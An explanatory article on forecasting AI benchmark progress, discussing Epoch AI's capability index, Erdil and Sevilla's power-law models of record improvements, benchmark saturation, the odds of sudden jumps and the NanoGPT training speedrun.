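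Epoch AI uses the same approach in its Epoch Capabilities Index, launched in October 2025. The index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* shows the effect of the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty. When a model's index rises from 140 to 150, its expected score on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, rises from 25% to 72%. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, the expected score rises only from 39% to 59%, because the slope is shallower.

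Neither version uses release dates to estimate capability. To forecast, Ho and colleagues plotted the leading models' capabilities against their release dates and extended the trend line. The line rose 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), and a year's progress was about equal to the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. To forecast a particular benchmark, one would put the projected capability into that benchmark's equation.

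Ho and colleagues ran one backtest, extending the capability trend from September 2024. It slightly underestimated progress over the following year, probably because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They had deliberately chosen a difficult starting date, just before those models appeared. But this is only one forecast from one date, and it doesn't test predictions of scores on individual benchmarks. Capability estimates can also shift as new results come in, as Epoch AI notes for its index, so a strict backtest would have to re-estimate them using only the scores available at the starting date.

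The trend may also not be a straight line. When Ho and colleagues allowed it to change once, they found that progress had accelerated in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Extending the faster rate for three years gives a gain of 2.1 units, compared with 1.65 at the average rate. The evidence for a change is uncertain, because their procedure also found accelerations in 38% of simulated histories that contained none.

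Scores on new, difficult benchmarks are also hard to forecast. If nearly every model scores close to zero, the data provide little information about the benchmark's slope or how capable a model must be to reach 50%. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of their newest benchmarks for this reason, which would make forecasts of those scores too low.

A single capability number can also miss specialised skills. On SWE-bench Verified, the equation predicted too high a score for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and too low a score for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ho and colleagues took this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimises its models more heavily for programming. They suggest that extrapolating the benchmark's own scores may work better where such differences matter.

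## Were benchmarks far from their limits, and are sudden jumps rare?

Erdil and Sevilla concluded from their fitted models that machine learning benchmarks were still far from saturation, and that sudden large improvements were unlikely but possible. The first conclusion depends on the decay exponent, β, and the second depends on the size of the noise.

### Why β = −1 is a dividing line

Each new speedrun record multiplies the old time by some factor, so on a logarithmic scale the improvements add up. If A is the size of the first improvement, the power law gives a total improvement of

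A × (1 + 2^β + 3^β + 4^β + …)

If β is −2, the sum in brackets is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds 1.65, so the record approaches a floor above zero. If β is −1, the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit, though very slowly, and the record eventually falls below any time one cares to name. The total is finite for every β below −1 and infinite for every other β. Erdil and Sevilla replace the sum with an integral to get a formula for the floor when β is below −1:

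floor = first record × exp(A / (β + 1))

With the coefficients from the first ten records (A = 0.131, β = −1.297), the floor is 64% of the first record, so a category that began at one hour could never get below about 38.5 minutes. Adding the improvements one by one gives 59%, because the integral used for the 64% figure understates the large early improvements. Both figures use the median improvement. Using the mean, which is about 1.5 times as large, lowers the floor to about 46%.

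Erdil and Sevilla also fitted the model to the first 50 records in each category and got α = −2.484 (A = 0.083) and β = −0.934, which implies no floor. The table shows the record under each fit as a share of the first record, with every improvement set to its median size.

| Record index | Ten-record fit | 50-record fit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | 78% |
| 50 | 68% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 46% |
| 1,000,000 | 60% | 15% |
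| Limit | 59% | 0% |

At the fiftieth record, the fits differ by only two percentage points. The gap becomes large only far beyond the records in the dataset, so the data provide little evidence about which limit is right. The 50-record fit has a limit of zero, which is impossible because no run can take zero time, but it predicts that even the millionth record would take 15% of the original time. The floor in the ten-record fit is also an unreliable guide to any single game. In *Breath of the Wild*, for example, the record fell to 11% of the first completed run.

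The 95% confidence interval for the average β is −1.514 to −1.081 in the ten-record fit and −1.011 to −0.858 in the 50-record fit. The intervals don't overlap, which suggests that improvements shrink quickly at first and more slowly later, and that no single exponent describes the whole history. Erdil and Sevilla accept that they can't tell whether a typical speedrun has a floor above zero, but in their conclusion they describe speedruns as "arguably close to saturation".

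### Does slow decay mean there is room left?

For machine-learning benchmarks, β was −0.573, well above −1. Erdil and Sevilla inferred that the benchmarks were generally far from their limits, because improvements would be shrinking much faster if the best systems were approaching the irreducible loss. They also suspected that most benchmarks have an irreducible loss above zero, in which case β can't stay near −0.5, and warned that the pattern might change as scores approached the limit. They concluded only that the models "weakly suggest" all this.

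The caution is justified, because systems can make most of the possible progress on a benchmark before the slowdown is visible in β. Suppose that 10% of the answers in a benchmark's key are wrong, so no system can get below an error rate of 10%. The first system has an error rate of 50%, and each new record removes a quarter of the remaining avoidable errors. The error rate falls to 40%, 32.5%, 26.9%, 22.7% and 19.5%. In log odds, these five improvements are 0.41, 0.33, 0.27, 0.23 and 0.19, and a power law fitted to them has a β of about −0.46. That is slower decay than Erdil and Sevilla found, even though systems have already made three-quarters of the possible progress. The slowdown becomes obvious only around the tenth improvement, but the benchmarks in their dataset averaged 3.6 improvements.

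Once a benchmark is saturated, meaning nobody can beat its best score, it also stops adding data to the regression, just when a slowdown would appear. And because all the benchmarks share one β, the estimate may not reveal that a few are near their limits if many others aren't.

Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) examined benchmarks individually in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*. They also used Papers with Code, with results up to mid-2021. They grouped 1,079 score histories from 654 benchmarks by shape, each with at least five entries spanning at least a year. About 43% showed continuous growth, 35% rose early and then levelled off, and 22% stagnated before a sharp rise.

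About a third of these histories had already flattened out when Erdil and Sevilla's data ended. But a history can flatten before it reaches the irreducible loss. Ott and colleagues rescaled each history to its own range, which makes the best reported result the ceiling, so a benchmark stuck at 60% accuracy because researchers lost interest has the same shape as one stuck at 99%. Ott and colleagues note that a plateau can come from a lack of technical progress, a lack of interest or a true limit, and that for most benchmarks nobody has worked out the best achievable score.

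Ott and colleagues also estimated, from a sample of 365 papers, that the website contained only about a third of all state-of-the-art results for the benchmarks they examined. If records are missing at random, the power law's exponent stays roughly the same. But if the missing records are mostly early ones, the fit treats later improvements, which are more similar in size, as the first few, and the fitted β is too close to zero. That would make benchmarks look further from their limits than they were.

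More recently, Epoch AI has written that benchmarks "tend to saturate within 1-3 years". In its data, GPT-4 (released in March 2023) scored 1% on a practice version of the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. GPT-5 (released in August 2025) scored 91%.

This is consistent with the claim that benchmarks had room left in 2021, since a score can only rise by 90 points if it has room to. But it is evidence against reading "far from saturation" as "many years from saturation". The model describes progress by the number of records rather than by time, so a benchmark far from its limit can still approach it soon if records come quickly or in large steps. Epoch AI's statement also covers newer benchmarks than those in the paper. A direct test would follow the paper's 435 benchmarks beyond November 2021 and compare their scores with an estimate of each one's irreducible loss.

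### How often would a jump occur?

In both models, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1 on a logarithmic scale, so an improvement two standard deviations above the median is e², or 7.4, times the median. If the noise is normally distributed, 2.3% of improvements are larger than that, which Erdil and Sevilla round to one in fifty. In their example, a benchmark's first improvement is one unit of log odds. With β at −0.5, the median improvement falls to about 0.135 units by the fifty-fifth, when the chance of another one-unit improvement is about 2%. They found, as they expected, that roughly 2% of the model's errors were as large as a factor of 7.4.

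The study describes such a jump as "an order of magnitude" larger than recent improvements, but 7.4 is not quite ten, and the fitted standard deviation for benchmarks was 1.08, not 1. The chance of a true tenfold jump also depends heavily on what the jump is compared to.

| Improvement at least ten times as large as | Chance per improvement |
|---|---|
| The median expected at that point | 1 in 61 |
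| The mean expected at that point | 1 in 270 |
| The previous improvement | 1 in 15 |

The mean gives a lower chance because it is well above the median, and the previous improvement gives a higher chance because it may have been unusually small.

Even a tenfold jump may not look dramatic. On the typical benchmark described earlier, the thirteenth improvement lowers the error rate from 25.2% to 24.3%. An improvement ten times as large would lower it to about 17%.

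These are chances per improvement, not per year or per benchmark. At 1 in 61, the 1,552 improvements in the dataset should include about 25 tenfold jumps. If researchers follow 100 benchmarks and each improves five times a year, they should see about eight such jumps a year. A single new system may also produce several at once. A jump on some benchmark is therefore not evidence against the model.

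The estimate is much less reliable for larger jumps. Under a normal distribution, an improvement 100 times the median has a chance of about 1 in 100,000, and 1,552 improvements are too few to test that figure. A new technique that changes the trend, as in *Ocarina of Time*, could make very large jumps more common than the normal distribution implies.

A jump on one benchmark is also different from a jump in general capability. In Epoch AI's data, the best score on the practice AIME was 10% until September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini, a reasoning model that scored 47%. In log odds, this improvement was roughly five times the previous one. Under the noise in the fitted model, about one improvement in seven would exceed the previous one by that factor, so this jump is fairly ordinary by that standard. But on FrontierMath, a much harder set of problems, o1-mini scored no more than 2%,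 about the same as earlier models.

Epoch AI's general capability index did rise unusually fast at the time. The highest value among the models listed rose 6.8 points in under three months, after rising only 4.3 points in the previous 15 months. The advance evidently went beyond one mathematics test, but nobody could have learned that from the test alone.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a competition that began in May 2024, provides a much longer series of machine-learning records. Contributors try to train a small language model, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 processors. The model must reach a fixed level of accuracy at predicting web text. METR counted 82 records by April 2026, during which time the training time fell from 45 minutes to under two.

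*Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein, Rappazzo and colleagues, 2024) contains the official list of records. The table below uses times from that list up to record 41. The time for record 81, 81.8 seconds, comes from *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026), a report by a team that then lowered the record to 81.2 seconds.

| Records | Time in minutes | Average reduction per record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 | 45 to 5.03 | 18% |
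| 12 to 21 | 5.03 to 2.93 | 5.8% |
| 21 to 41 | 3.01 to 2.35 | 1.25% |
| 41 to 81 | 2.35 to 1.36 | 1.35% |

Record 21 has two times because the organisers changed the timing rules and software, then timed it again.

Gains shrank rapidly over the first 20 or so records and then stopped shrinking, as METR also concluded. After record 19, contributors cut the time by a further 57% without any single step above 8%, and the average proportional gain per record stayed about the same. With β at −1 and the same total reduction, gains would have fallen from about 3% per record to 0.7%. The average gain over records 41 to 81 would have been about half the average over records 21 to 41, but it was slightly higher. Individual gains between records 21 and 41 ranged from 0.2% to 3.6%, so the small rise could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to have hidden a halving.

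One forum comment reports a different pattern, in which a fit of log time against log record index breaks at record 12, with a slope of −0.80 before the break and a stable −0.53 after it. A straight line on such a plot corresponds to β = −1, with steadily shrinking gains. The comment is weak evidence because it passes on a chatbot's summary without the calculation. The record times also don't support a stable slope, since it was about −0.38 between records 21 and 41 and about −0.80 between records 41 and 81.

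The series also shows that a plateau can be misleading. From late January to early July 2025, the record fell only from 3.014 to 2.966 minutes on the revised timing. By 4 October it was 2.358, a drop of about 20% in roughly three months. A reader of *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* admitted thinking the competition had saturated. Several months of slow progress were a poor guide to how much the record could still improve, just as a gentle β is a poor guide to the room left on a benchmark.

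*modded nanoGPT WR* offers a possible reason. It describes a couple of dozen attempted changes, most of which made training worse. Replacing an existing component rarely helped, because other contributors had spent months tuning it. A small addition to the model's attention mechanism did help, allowing a shorter training run that saved 0.6 seconds, or 0.7%. New parts may therefore still improve a design whose existing parts are close to their limits.

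The official list contains one improvement more than ten times as large as the one before it. Record 29 cut the time by 2.9%, about 16 times the 0.18% saved by record 28. The ratio is large because record 28 saved so little, and a 2.9% gain is too small to call a breakthrough. The largest reductions, of about 30% each, all came within the first 12 records, when gains of 10% were common.

### Why the gains may have stayed level

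Contributors might have kept gains steady by working harder on each record. METR estimated their effort from interviews with two leading contributors and a language model's analysis of the submitted code. Its figures imply that effort per record hardly changed, from about 18 hours up to record 19 to about 21 hours afterwards. But METR calls the language model's estimates very speculative, and they leave out a good deal of work. One contributor put his background thinking and discussion at about 500 hours over a year, compared with METR's total of 1,650 hours for everyone. AI may also have added unmeasured effort, since AI agents are credited, alongside human partners, with four of the records in the official record history.

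The early gains partly reflect ideas from elsewhere. An earlier METR analysis classified 77 records by where their ideas came from, with help from an AI coding tool. Most of the first 20 used or adapted existing research. Record 12, for instance, cut the time by 30% mainly by adopting a newly released software library. Only one of the 20, a new training algorithm called Muon, was an invention, compared with a third of later records. The early decline may therefore have been steep because contributors were using up known techniques, and the level stretch may reflect the pace at which they find new ones. A benchmark that starts with the best available methods might have no steep phase.

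The rules may also keep the gain per record from shrinking. Anyone who changes the training method must run it enough times to show statistically that the model still reaches the target, so a tiny gain is hardly worth submitting. Contributors can instead combine several small changes into one record. Record 40, one of the larger recent gains, combined a new technique with various adjustments to settings. The gain per record can stay level even as the gain per idea falls, if people bundle more ideas into each record.

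Finally, this is only one competition, and a few participants have a large influence on its results. METR found that ten of the 38 contributors accounted for 90% of the total speedup. In the official list, one person set nine of the 16 records numbered 26 to 41, so the pace in that period may have depended as much on who took part as on how much room for improvement was left.
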